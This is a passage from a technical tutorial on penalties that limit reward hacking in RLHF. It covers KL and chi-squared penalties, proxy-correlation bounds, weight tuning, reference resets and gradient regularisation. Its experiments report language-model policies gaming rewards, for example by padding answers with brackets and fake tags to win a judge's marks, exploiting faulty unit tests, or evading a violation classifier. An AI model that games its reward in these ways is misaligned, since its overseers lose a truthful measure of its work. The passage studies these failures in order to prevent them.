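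Reversing the KL divergence to minimise KL(p‖π), where p is the conditioned reference model, preserves variety because it penalises the policy for abandoning any passing output. In the same example, though, the best policy by this measure passed only 39% of the time, barely more than the reference model. The policy's limited capacity forced it to give up either variety or accuracy. Dymetman found that even a policy with enough capacity to represent the conditioned distribution could collapse at small β, because the steep early gains in pass rate drove training towards a few outputs.

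Some researchers have stopped using the KL penalty in this kind of training because, according to Dymetman, they consider it too conservative for long chains of reasoning. Removing the penalty also removes a basis for choosing among the policies that pass, unless something else in the training provides one.

### How far a correlated proxy can mislead

The three-answer calculation relied on knowing the true rewards. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, ask what a trainer can guarantee knowing only the correlation between the proxy and the true reward on the reference model's behaviour. They argue that designers pick a proxy because it tracks what they want under ordinary conditions. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for good traffic flow when people drive normally, but not when a car blocks a slip road so that motorway traffic can go faster.

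Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy r-correlated if this correlation, r, is greater than zero. (This r is a single number, unlike the reward r(y).) A learned reward model meets this condition if it is accurate enough on the reference model's outputs. For example, if its mean squared error is at most 20% of the variance of the true reward, r is at least 0.8. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and ending with less true reward than the reference model. The three-answer policy at β = 1 is therefore reward hacking, while the one at β = 2 narrowly falls outside the definition, although its true reward has already fallen from the peak.

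Their guarantee uses the chi-squared divergence,

χ²(P‖Q) = Σ P(y)²/Q(y) − 1

Theorem 5.1 of the paper holds for any policy that never does anything the reference model wouldn't do:

(true gain)/σ_true ≥ (1/r)[(proxy gain)/σ − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

The gains are increases in mean reward over the reference model. The standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the reference model are σ_true and σ, and χ² measures how far the policy is from the reference model.

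The proof splits the proxy, after scaling, into r times the true reward plus an error whose variance under the reference model is 1 − r². Changing the policy can shift the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation under the reference model times √χ². So at most √((1 − r²)χ²) of the proxy gain can come from the error, and the rest must come from the true reward.

In the three-answer example, r is 0.51, σ is 0.67 and σ_true is 0.51. With these values, the theorem gives a lower bound for each policy in the table.

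| β | Proxy gain | √χ² | Guaranteed change in true reward | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.24 | at least +0.024 | +0.030 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.83 | at least +0.0019 | +0.0019 |
| 1 | 2.26 | 4.65 | no worse than −0.61 | −0.51 |

To get the best guarantee, a trainer should maximise the right-hand side of the theorem. This means maximising the proxy reward minus λ√χ², with

λ = σ√(1 − r²)

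The penalty weight falls slowly as the correlation r rises, from 0.86σ at r = 0.51 to 0.6σ at r = 0.8 and 0.2σ at r = 0.98.

The rule requires an estimate of the correlation r, and a rare hack can make that estimate too high. Answers A and B have identical proxy and true rewards, so the correlation falls below 1 only because of C. An auditor who collects 200 gold labels on the reference model's answers has a 13% chance of never seeing C. The estimated correlation would then be exactly 1, the rule would set the penalty weight to zero, and the trained policy would always answer C.

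The theorem also doesn't guarantee that any improvement is possible. For every correlation strictly between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case in which a better policy exists but the guaranteed gain is never positive. In such a case, a trainer who maximises the guaranteed gain keeps the reference model, which is safe but brings no improvement.

### Chi-squared against KL

The two divergences differ most in how they treat outputs that have become much more likely. For an output whose probability has risen by a factor of ρ, KL divergence includes log ρ in its average, and chi-squared includes ρ − 1. These terms are close at ρ = 1.5, where they are 0.41 and 0.5, but at ρ = 47, which C reached at β = 1, they are 3.9 and 46.

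In the best policy under a KL penalty, the factor ρ grows exponentially with the reward, while under a chi-squared penalty it grows linearly, and any output whose reward falls below a certain level gets no probability. For the three-answer example, the rule gives λ = 0.57, and the best policy then never answers A, answers B 86% of the time and answers C 14%. Its mean true reward is 1.72, above the guaranteed 1.60 and well above the 1.41 that the best KL penalty achieves. The hack is more common than at β = 4, but the gain from moving so much probability from A to B outweighs the loss.

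The example favours chi-squared because A was worth abandoning. Losing A would matter if it were the only acceptable answer for some users. A chi-squared penalty protects against large increases in probability but not against loss of variety, whereas a KL penalty never removes an answer entirely.

Before Laidlaw and colleagues suggested the change, Huang and colleagues had proposed chi-squared divergence for learning directly from preference pairs, in a mainly theoretical paper.

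### Penalising where actions lead

A chatbot that writes one answer to one prompt has no behaviour beyond that answer, but a system that acts repeatedly can stay close to the reference model at every step and still reach a quite different outcome from the one the reference model would have reached.

Suppose a machine starts in a good state, and at each step the reference policy has a 1% chance of taking an action that moves it permanently to a bad one. A new policy raises this chance to 2%. The KL divergence between the two policies' actions is only 0.004 per step in the good state and zero in the bad state, where they behave identically. But after 100 steps, the chance of still being in the good state is 13% under the new policy, compared with 37% under the reference policy.

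Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that penalizing the difference between action distributions cannot guarantee an improvement, whatever the penalty's weight. This holds for a broad family of divergences that includes KL and χ². Their guarantee instead uses the χ² divergence between occupancy measures, which record how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there. In one of their experiments, the policy controls a diabetic patient's insulin, and the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at every step stays close to the reference in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

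Occupancy measures can't be read directly from a policy, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate them by training a second network to tell the policy's visits from the reference policy's visits. The network's output approximates the logarithm of the ratio of the two frequencies, and training subtracts a penalty based on it from the reward. The chi-squared penalty exponentiates the network's output, and training crashed when the researchers didn't limit the size of the penalty.

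Language models that answer a single prompt don't need this network. Each prompt comes from a fixed set, so the policy influences only the answer, and the two ways of measuring divergence give the same result. For KL, this holds even if each word counts as a separate action, because only one sequence of words produces any given text. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two measures to differ for agents that hold long conversations or use tools, since a user's reply or a changed file depends on what the agent did earlier.

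### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested both choices, the divergence and what it compares, in five settings where they could measure a stand-in for the true reward:

- In a traffic simulator, the policy drives a few cars among human drivers. The proxy is average speed, and the true reward is a short commute.
- In a pandemic simulator, it sets the level of lockdown. The proxy leaves out the political cost.
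- In glucose control, it gives insulin to a simulated patient. The proxy stresses cost, and the true reward is the patient's health.
- In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes. The proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato looks watered.
- In language-model training, the policy has 1.4 billion parameters. The proxy is a reward model built from a model with 70 million parameters, and the "true" reward is a reward model with 8 billion.

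The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty weight for each method. Higher is better. The traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

| Environment | Reference | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on actions | KL on visited states and actions | Chi-squared on visited states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
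| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as on actions | same as on actions |

Optimising the proxy without a penalty did serious harm in every case. In glucose control, a KL penalty on actions did not beat the reference policy at any of the 14 weights tried, while a penalty on visited states and actions recovered most of the possible gain. A policy trained directly on the true reward scored −43.4. Changing what was penalised mattered far more in glucose control than replacing KL with chi-squared, which made a large difference only in the tomato world.

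The pandemic results show that staying close to a mediocre reference can limit performance. Training on the true reward scored −2.65, while the chi-squared penalty on visited states and actions scored only −11.17. The best penalty in this environment was KL on visited states alone, at −10.24, so chi-squared isn't always the best choice.

For the language model, the difference between 16.81 and 16.94 is small, and the stronger evidence for chi-squared is its reliability. GPT-4o mini compared the trained models' answers with the reference model's. In five chi-squared runs, the trained model won 52% to 54% of comparisons. Four KL runs were similar, but in the fifth the model hacked the reward and won only 12%. Chi-squared also tolerated a wider range of penalty weights. It beat the reference model at every weight tested from 0.0008 to 0.08, a hundredfold range, while KL did so only at 0.025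 and 0.08. In glucose control, however, both divergences had a workable range of about fivefold for penalties on visited states and actions.

Laidlaw and colleagues selected the best weights using the true reward, which a real trainer can't observe. When the chi-squared penalty compared visited states and actions, the best weight was 0.2σ in three environments and 0.02σ in the pandemic simulator. The theorem's rule guards against the worst error compatible with a given correlation, so a smaller weight may do better when the actual errors are milder. The language-model runs penalised χ² instead of its square root, so they didn't test the theorem's exact objective. All the language models were small, and their "true" reward was only a better proxy. The researchers didn't train a policy on that reward for comparison because they found that a policy could hack it too with enough optimisation.

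### Several reference models

A trainer may have more than one model worth staying close to, such as one tuned for safety and another for medicine. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) derives the best policy when the objective is

E_π[r(y)] − β Σ αᵢ KL(π‖πᵢ)

Each πᵢ is a reference model, and the weights αᵢ sum to 1. Since KL is an average of logarithms, the weighted sum of penalties is the same, apart from a constant, as a single penalty towards the weighted geometric mean of the reference models:

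π(y) = π₁(y)^α₁ × π₂(y)^α₂ × … × exp(r(y)/β)/Z

A geometric mean is low whenever one component is very low. Suppose the trainer in the three-answer example adds a second reference model that gives A 50%, B 49.99% and C 0.01%, and weights the two models equally. At β = 1, the probability of the hack falls from 47% to 8%, and the mean true reward rises from 0.87 to 1.55. If the reference were an ordinary average of the two models, the hack would still get 30%. With the geometric mean, the best policy never gives an answer that has zero probability under any reference model.

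This veto is useful when the reference models have different flaws, because a hack that is likely under one model may be very unlikely under another. But it can also suppress good answers when one model lacks relevant training. A model trained on very little French would suppress French answers even if the others write them well. Giving that model a smaller weight reduces the effect, but if it assigns an answer zero probability, any positive weight still rules the answer out.

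Reversing the direction of every penalty, to KL(πᵢ‖π), replaces the geometric mean with the ordinary weighted average, so the policy keeps some probability on anything that any reference model would say. The best policy then has the form

π(y) = β × (average of the reference models)/(c − r(y))

with c chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. This form preserves variety but does less to contain a hack, because the reversed divergence mainly charges for making the reference models' usual answers rarer. With the single reference model from the example and β = 4, C gets 17%, compared with 3% under the usual direction. At β = 1 it gets 78%.

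*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* also bounds how quickly the learned policy approaches the best one as the number of preference comparisons, n, grows. For the usual direction of the KL penalty, the shortfall in the penalised objective shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, and the bound is smaller when β is larger. For the reversed direction, the bound shrinks as 1/√n. These rates are of little use for datasets of realistic size, because the 1/n bound contains a factor of exp(4R), where R is the largest possible reward. With R = 6, as in the three-answer example, that factor is about 26 billion. The paper reports no experiments, so it does not show how often the flaws of real reference models differ enough for one model to block reward hacks that another would allow.

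## Setting the strength of a penalty

In the three-answer example, a KL penalty with a weight of 4 improved the policy, while a weight of 1 allowed a reward hack to dominate. Trainers can use the rule λ = σ√(1 − r²) to find a safe weight only if they know how well the proxy correlates with the true reward. Otherwise, they can compare several weights, let an algorithm adjust the weight during training, or change what the penalty measures.

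### Comparing weights with gold labels

The most direct way to set a penalty's weight is a sweep, which means training one policy at each of several weights, scoring the results with gold labels, and keeping the best policy.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of what such a sweep would show. They replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They used these labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the outputs with the 6-billion-parameter model, so they could measure "true" reward throughout training at almost no cost.

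They plotted true reward against d, the square root of the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. When they optimised by sampling many answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score, the curve that fitted best was

R(d) = d(a − b d)

For reinforcement learning it was

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

Here a and b are fitted numbers that depend on the method and the reward model. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. Under the second formula, the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1). With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the true reward is highest at a KL divergence of 20, and at 148 the policy is no better than the reference model. With b = 0.5, the peak moves to 7.4. A modest change in the quality of the reward model can therefore more than halve the best KL divergence.

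Gao, Schulman and Hilton also trained with KL penalties of different weights. The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL distance, but not the true reward. A penalised policy followed the same curve of true reward as an unpenalised one but stopped earlier, so the penalty acted like early stopping. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings. If it held generally, a trainer could replace a sweep of penalty weights with a single run without a penalty, save copies of the policy along the way, and use gold labels to choose among them.

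A more recent experiment suggests that a penalty can do more than early stopping. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 model to follow general instructions, using early stopping in every run. Adding a KL penalty raised the share of answers that beat a set of reference answers from 12.8% to 16.9% for the smallest model, from 21.7% to 27.6% for the middle one, and from 44.2% to 52.8% for the largest. GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the training preferences and judged the results, so some of the gain may be specific to that judge. Still, a gain of 4 to 9 points over early stopping alone is hard to reconcile with the idea that the two methods have the same effect.

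A sweep also needs enough gold labels to tell the weights apart. With 200 labels per policy, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 3.5 points. If a trainer tests ten equally good weights, the top-scoring one will look about 5 points better than it is by luck, so the trainer should measure the chosen policy again with fresh labels. Luck also affects the training runs, as in Laidlaw and colleagues' five KL runs, only one of which resulted in reward hacking.

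### Aiming for a chosen distance

The same β can have quite different effects in different projects, because its effect depends on the scale of the rewards and on the reference model. Doubling every reward, for example, has the same effect as halving β. Some trainers therefore choose a target KL divergence and use a controller to adjust β until the policy reaches it.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used such a controller at OpenAI, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. After each batch, it computes the relative error

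e = (measured KL − target KL)/target KL

limits e to the range from −0.2 to 0.2, and multiplies β by 1 + 0.1e. Suppose the target is 6, the policy has reached 9, and β is 0.1. The relative error is 0.5, which the controller cuts to 0.2, so β rises by 2% to 0.102. At this rate, β takes 35 batches to double. The slow response keeps one unusual batch from upsetting training, but it also means that a policy that has found a reward hack can move well past the target before the penalty catches up.

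A target makes runs easier to compare because every policy ends at about the same distance. The trainer still has to choose that distance, and the fitted curves suggest that the best choice depends on the reward model. The target is also an average over prompts. If 90% of prompts have a KL divergence of 1 and the other 10% have a divergence of 51, the average is 6, so a controller with a target of 6 doesn't adjust β even though the policy has changed drastically on a tenth of its prompts. Divergence also adds up over the words of an answer, so a target that suits 50-word summaries is much stricter per word for 500-word answers.

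### Stating a limit and letting a multiplier find the weight

Designers often find it easier to say how much of something they will tolerate than how many points of reward it should cost. Suppose they accept harmful content in at most 5% of answers. They then want the policy that maximises the average reward among those that keep the violation rate v at or below the limit c. The standard approach combines the two in a single expression,

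L(π, λ) = average reward − λ(v − c)

Training adjusts the policy to raise L, while a second rule adjusts λ to lower it, without letting it fall below zero:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(v − c))

The step size η sets how quickly the weight changes. With a limit of 5%, a measured violation rate of 8% and a step size of 10, the weight rises from 1.0 to 1.0 + 10 × 0.03 = 1.3. It keeps rising while the violation rate is above the limit and falls when the rate is below it. If the policy would stay within the limit without a penalty, the weight falls to zero and the constraint has no effect.

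The weight λ is a Lagrange multiplier, like the numbers that set the averages in distributional control. Once training settles, designers can use its value to estimate how much average reward they would gain by relaxing the limit slightly. At λ = 1.3, relaxing the limit by one percentage point would raise the average reward by about 0.013.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied this method to language models in *Safe RLHF*. They asked annotators to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements. A multiplier held the average cost below a limit. Moskovitz and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, used multipliers to counter overoptimisation. Their reward was the sum of several scores, each of which tracked quality only up to a certain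 value. They estimated those values and used them as limits, so that a policy gained nothing by raising any score further.

Random error in the measured violation rate causes random changes in the weight. With 200 samples, a rate near 5% has a standard error of 1.5 points, so the 8% in the example is only about two standard errors above the limit. Even if the true rate is exactly 5%, chance alone will typically move the weight by 0.15 at each step. Measuring 800 samples would halve this movement. Cutting the step size to 1 would reduce it tenfold, but the weight would then take 33 steps to rise from 1.0 to 2.0 if the violation rate stayed at 8%. The weight can also overshoot, because it keeps growing until the violation rate falls to the limit, and by then it may be higher than necessary.

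The limit applies only to detected violations. If a classifier misses half of them, a measured rate of 5% means a true rate of about 10%. If the policy learns to produce violations that the classifier misses, the measured rate falls and the controller relaxes the penalty. This problem would be visible in gold labels on the final policy's outputs but not in the multiplier.

### Raising the weight on a schedule

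A trainer who wants every case to satisfy a requirement, not just the average, can start with a small penalty and keep increasing it. Lanzillotta, Albisani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sample-wise Constrained Learning via a Sequential Penalty Approach* on a network that classifies handwritten digits. The network first compressed each image to 20 numbers. It then had to identify the digit and redraw the image from those 20 numbers, with a mean squared error of at most 0.01 on each image. The penalty was proportional to any error above that limit, and its weight grew by a fixed percentage after each of 250 passes through the data.

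For comparison, they trained networks with a fixed penalty on the whole redrawing error. The table gives averages over three runs on test images.

| Penalty | Starting weight | Final weight (approximate) | Digits identified correctly | Images within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 10 | 10 | 97.7% | 18.0% |
| Fixed | 100 | 100 | 97.1% | 68.6% |
| Fixed | 1,000 | 1,000 | 95.5% | 82.5% |
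| Growing 1% per pass | 10 | 120 | 97.3% | 53.4% |
| Growing 0.5% per pass | 100 | 350 | 97.0% | 68.1% |
| Growing 1% per pass | 100 | 1,200 | 96.5% | 73.8% |
| Growing 2% per pass | 100 | 14,000 | 95.3% | 74.6% |
| Growing 1% per pass | 1,000 | 12,000 | 94.9% | 74.3% |

The growing penalty was easier to set. A hundredfold change in its starting weight moved the share of images within the limit from 53% to 74%, while the same change in the fixed weight moved it from 18% to 83%. But it didn't give better results. A fixed weight of 100 about matched the slowest-growing penalty, and a fixed weight of 1,000 beat the two most aggressive ones on both measures. A fixed weight of a few hundred could probably have matched the compromises offered by the growing penalties in between, but nobody tested this.

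The networks with growing penalties met the limit more often on training images than on test images. With 2% growth, 84.2% of training images met it, compared with 74.6% of test images. With a fixed weight of 1,000, the rates were closer, at 85.2% and 82.5%. A likely reason is that the growing penalty stops reducing the error at the limit, so training leaves many images just inside it, and similar new images fall just outside. The fixed penalty keeps reducing the error below the limit, which leaves a margin. A designer who uses a limit could get the same protection by setting it stricter than necessary.

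Lanzillotta and colleagues proved that, under suitable conditions, a growing penalty leads to a solution that satisfies the constraints. The proof uses the square of each violation, but their experiments penalised the violation itself because the squared version was less stable. Squaring can also leave some violation however large the penalty strength τ becomes. Suppose the goal is to maximise x subject to x ≤ 0. For positive x, a squared penalty changes the objective to x − (τ/2)x², which is largest at x = 1/τ. A linear penalty changes it to x − τx, and the solution is exactly x = 0 once τ exceeds 1.

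The benefit of stating a limit was clearer in their second experiment, which hid a 200-bit message in chest X-rays. The existing system balanced the message against image quality with a fixed weight, and a disease classifier was less accurate on its marked images for all 14 conditions tested. The researchers instead required a minimum image quality of 30, 40 or 50 decibels, where each additional 10 decibels cuts the squared error to a tenth. At 40 decibels and above, the classifier's scores barely changed, although more bits of the message came out wrong. The existing system might have done as well with a larger weight, but nobody could have known in advance what weight to use, whereas a hospital can say what image quality its radiologists need.

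Increasing the penalty weight on a schedule suits a requirement that is certain and achievable. If no network can meet the limit, the weight keeps rising and training sacrifices its other objectives for a small reduction in violations. A multiplier has the same problem, but it stops growing once the policy meets the limit.

### Moving the reference model

A KL penalty can also become too strong as training goes on, because a policy that has improved necessarily differs from the one it started as. One response is to periodically replace the reference model with a copy of the current policy. This resets the measured divergence to zero, so the policy can keep changing.

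In theory, a reset only weakens the penalty. The best policy after one round is proportional to π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β). If that policy becomes the reference model for a second round, the result is proportional to π₀(y) exp(2r(y)/β). In general, i rounds at a given β lead to the same policy as one round at β/i. In the three-answer example, two rounds at β = 2 would raise the probability of the reward hack from 9% to 47%, because the second round's reference model includes any increase from the first.

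In practice, resets sometimes do better than a weaker penalty. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, with a large reward model in place of human judges. The table shows the percentage of their models' summaries that this judge preferred to the reference summaries.

| Model | Fixed KL penalty | KL penalty with resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
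| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Three of the four models improved by 8 to 16 points, and the strongest didn't improve. For the smaller Pythia model, the researchers also tried lower values of β without resets, but none matched the true reward reached with resets. If the best policy is the same with or without resets, the gain must come from the path that training takes. After each reset, the reward climbed quickly and levelled off. The policy had to train past that point before it settled where small changes to its parameters made little difference to the reward. The proxy also agreed better with the judge there. The researchers therefore reset at fixed intervals long enough to include this later phase, instead of resetting as soon as the reward stalled.

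Results on other tasks are more modest. In *FABSVer*, Pan, Bao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models to solve mathematics problems and check their own solutions, resetting the reference model every four passes through the data. This raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.0 point for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 0.6 for the 3-billion and 1.5 for the 7-billion. The models also improved by 1.7 to 6.2 points at judging their own answers. In the general instruction-following test by Ackermann and colleagues, resets did better than an ordinary KL penalty at one model size and worse at the other two.

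Pan and colleagues justify resets with an inequality:

average reward ≤ KL(π‖π₀) + log E_π₀[exp(r(y))]

The last term is fixed, so if the divergence stops growing, the bound on the reward stops growing too. But the bound is too loose to show that the penalty was holding the reward back. Suppose the reference model solves 10% of problems and each solution earns a reward of 1. The inequality allows a perfect score once the divergence reaches 0.84, but a policy needs a divergence of at least log 10, about 2.3, to achieve one. The ablation is better evidence that the penalty was holding the reward back, because the models with resets ended training with higher rewards.

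He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, move the reference model gradually. Many algorithms already limit how far each update can take the policy from its current version, in addition to the penalty for leaving the initial model. He and colleagues put both into one penalty:

β[α KL(π‖π₀) + (1 − α) KL(π‖πₜ)]

Here πₜ is the current version of the policy, and α sets the balance. As with any pair of reference models, this is equivalent to a single penalty towards their weighted geometric mean, which moves as the policy does. The penalty doesn't weaken without limit, as it would with repeated resets, because π and πₜ coincide once training settles. The second term then vanishes, leaving an ordinary penalty towards the initial model with weight αβ.

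In a test on 1,000 requests for help, a language-model judge preferred the trained model's answers to the initial model's 80.9% of the time after standard training, and 88.4% or 90.4% with two versions of the combined penalty. The combined penalty also produced more reward at the same distance from the initial model, so its advantage does not come only from letting the policy move further. But that reward came from the proxy, so the judge's preferences are the only evidence of a real improvement.

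### Penalising steep rewards

The observation about resets led Ackermann and colleagues to a penalty that doesn't use a reference model. It discourages the policy from settling where the reward changes steeply:

maximise J − γ‖∇J‖²

J is the average proxy reward, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters, and γ is the penalty weight. This is called gradient regularisation.

The idea is that many reward hacks are narrow peaks. A language model acting as judge may give full marks to a wrong answer with one odd arrangement of brackets, and low marks to nearly identical answers without it. True quality shouldn't vary so sharply. Suppose it can differ by at most m between two very similar answers, but the proxy's scores for them differ by more than K, where K is larger than m. The proxy must then be wrong about how strongly a rater would prefer one to the other. Ackermann and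 colleagues proved that if a fraction P of the pairs a policy produces are like this, the proxy's average loss on preference data exceeds the lowest possible by at least

2[σ(K) − σ(m)]²P

where σ is the logistic function. With K = 3 and m = 0.5, that is about 0.22P. A further result, which links steepness in the parameters to steepness between answers, assumes that outputs are continuous quantities with Gaussian noise. Text isn't like that, and there is no agreed way to measure how similar two answers are, so for language models the argument is only a motivation.

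Computing the penalty exactly would be slow, so the researchers approximated it. They calculated the gradient, shifted the parameters slightly along it, recalculated the gradient and used the difference. This raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds it takes to generate the answers.

The method was tested on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with two kinds of reward. One came from a rule that compared the final answer with the answer key, and the other from a small language model that was given the correct answer and scored the solution from 1 to 5. The table gives accuracy on test problems.

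| Training | Rule, 0.5B model | Rule, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the language model as judge and no penalty, the larger policy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. The researchers saw policies in this experiment filling their answers with brackets and invented formatting tags, which earned high marks from the judge. A KL penalty prevented most of the damage, and gradient regularisation did better still. It also did best in the instruction-following test, with a win rate of 59.2% for the largest model, compared with 52.8% for the KL penalty. (The results for the 1.5B model on GSM8K come from one run each, and those for the 0.5B model from three.)

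This still leaves the problem of choosing a weight, since γ needs a value too, and the researchers searched for the best one, as they did for the KL penalty. The method also doesn't protect against an error that covers a wide range of answers. If a judge rewards any confident tone, for example, small changes to an answer make little difference to its score, and the policy can settle on confident answers without penalty. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they didn't see it in their experiments. Another reason for caution is that, according to Lambert, many alternatives to the KL penalty have appeared in the literature and then disappeared by the next generation of models.

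### Why some developers drop the KL penalty

In the GSM8K results, the KL penalty helped most with a judge that the policy could fool, and it hurt or made little difference with a rule that compares answers. With the rule, the smaller model scored 52.1% without the penalty and 44.2% with it, while the larger model lost only half a point. One likely reason is that the smaller model had to move further from its starting policy. By the formula for hard constraints, always passing the rule would require a KL divergence of at least 3.5 for the smaller model, which started at 3.0%, and at least 1.0 for the larger model, which started at 37.5%.

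Developers who train on mathematics with an answer key therefore have reason to leave the penalty out. They also avoid running the reference model on every output. Ackermann and colleagues report that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, two openly released models from 2025, left it out, while those of Kimi K2 kept it. For training on human preferences, Lambert reports that most implementations still used a KL penalty in 2026. Practice differs because the reward models used in preference training are easier to exploit than answer keys.

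Some automatic checks are easier to exploit than an answer key. Unit tests often accept incorrect code, and a policy trained on them without a penalty can learn to exploit those errors. Even a sound rule can cause problems when combined with others. On GSM8K, where the reward also included points for correct formatting, Ackermann and colleagues found that training without a penalty optimised the formatting reward at the expense of correct answers. On harder mathematics problems, accuracy without a penalty improved in every difficulty group for the first 250 steps. After that, it kept rising slightly for the easiest group but fell by about 1 to 2 points for the rest.

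The KL penalty can also protect abilities that the reward doesn't measure. Lambert describes experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues in which the divergence between the trained and initial models, measured only on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in how much the models forgot of earlier tasks. A developer who drops the penalty can still track this divergence as a warning sign of forgetting. When training on human preferences lowered InstructGPT's scores on public language benchmarks, its developers addressed forgetting more directly. They added a term, with its own weight to set, that rewarded the model for continuing to predict ordinary text from its original training data.

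### How KL estimators change the penalty

Two projects that report the same β may apply quite different penalties. The KL divergence is an average over every possible answer, so software has to estimate it from the answers that the policy happens to produce. Let ρ be the ratio π(y)/π₀(y) for one of these answers. Three estimators are common:

k₁ = log ρ

k₂ = ½(log ρ)²

k₃ = 1/ρ − 1 + log ρ

The average of k₁ over the policy's answers is exactly the KL divergence, but individual values vary widely and can be negative. Adding 1/ρ − 1, which averages to zero, to k₁ gives k₃. k₃ has the same average as k₁, is never negative, and usually varies less when the two models are similar. It therefore looks like a better measure of the distance between them.

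Training, however, depends on how the penalty changes when the policy changes. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a good estimate of the KL divergence can therefore make a poor penalty. A KL penalty should push down the log-probability of each sampled answer with a force of β log ρ, so that an answer that has become much more likely is pushed down strongly. PPO, the algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, does this by subtracting β log ρ from each answer's reward. Minimising k₂ directly has the same effect on average, because its derivative contains the same log ρ.

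Minimising k₁ directly has no useful effect. The reference model's probabilities are constants, so they drop out of the derivative, and the penalty pushes every sampled answer by the same amount. These pushes cancel on average because probabilities must sum to 1. In a test by Liu and colleagues on mathematics problems, training with this penalty at a nominal β of 0.5 was almost indistinguishable from training without it.

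The widely used algorithm GRPO minimises k₃, which gives a force of β(1 − 1/ρ). The table compares this with the correct force for β = 1. Negative values push the answer's probability back up.

| ρ, the answer's probability relative to the reference model | Correct force | Force from minimising k₃ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.3 | −9 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
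| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.999 |

The two agree when the policy is close to the reference model. But the force from k₃ never exceeds 1 for an answer that has become far more likely, such as a reward hack. If an answer has become rare, the force is too strong, and a single such answer can cause a very large update.

A short calculation shows what k₃ penalises instead. Averaged over the policy's answers, its force is

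Σ π(y)(1 − π₀(y)/π(y))∇log π(y) = −Σ π₀(y)∇log π(y)

because the terms without π₀ cancel. The right-hand side is the gradient of KL(π₀‖π), the divergence in the opposite direction. A trainer who means to penalise KL(π‖π₀) thus gets the reversed penalty, which does less to contain a hack. (GRPO applies the estimator word by word, so for longer texts the match is only approximate.)

Liu and colleagues compared k₂ and k₃ as penalties at the same β. Both restrained the policy, but k₂ kept it closer to the reference model and made its rewards vary less. They accept that k₃'s weaker restraint might suit a trainer who wants a looser penalty late in training. But a trainer who chose β assuming it applied to the ordinary KL divergence would unintentionally get that looser penalty with k₃.

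Reusing data causes a second discrepancy. To save time, trainers often make several updates with one batch of answers, but after the first update the batch no longer represents what the policy would produce. PPO corrects for this by weighting each answer by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. This weighting also corrects a KL penalty included in the reward. A KL penalty added as a separate term needs its own correction, and Liu and colleagues found that implementations commonly omit it.

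GRPO divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation but doesn't rescale the KL penalty. Relative to the original rewards, this is equivalent to multiplying the penalty weight β by the standard deviation. With pass/fail rewards, the effective weight is 0.5β for a prompt on which the policy passes half the time and 0.14β for one on which it passes 2% of the time. The penalty is therefore weaker when successes are rare, which is also when a false pass from the verifier has the most influence on what the policy learns.

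Because of these differences, a β copied from another project may not restrain the policy to the same degree. Trainers can check by sampling fresh answers from the policy, averaging log ρ over them, and comparing the resulting distance with the one they intended.

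## Penalties written by hand for length, format and side effects

A KL penalty discourages every kind of change from the reference model, good or bad. To discourage one behaviour, such as long-winded answers, a designer can write a penalty for that behaviour alone. The rule is often simple, since a program can count words or look for a tag. Choosing the penalty's weight is harder, because it determines how much performance on other objectives to trade for compliance.

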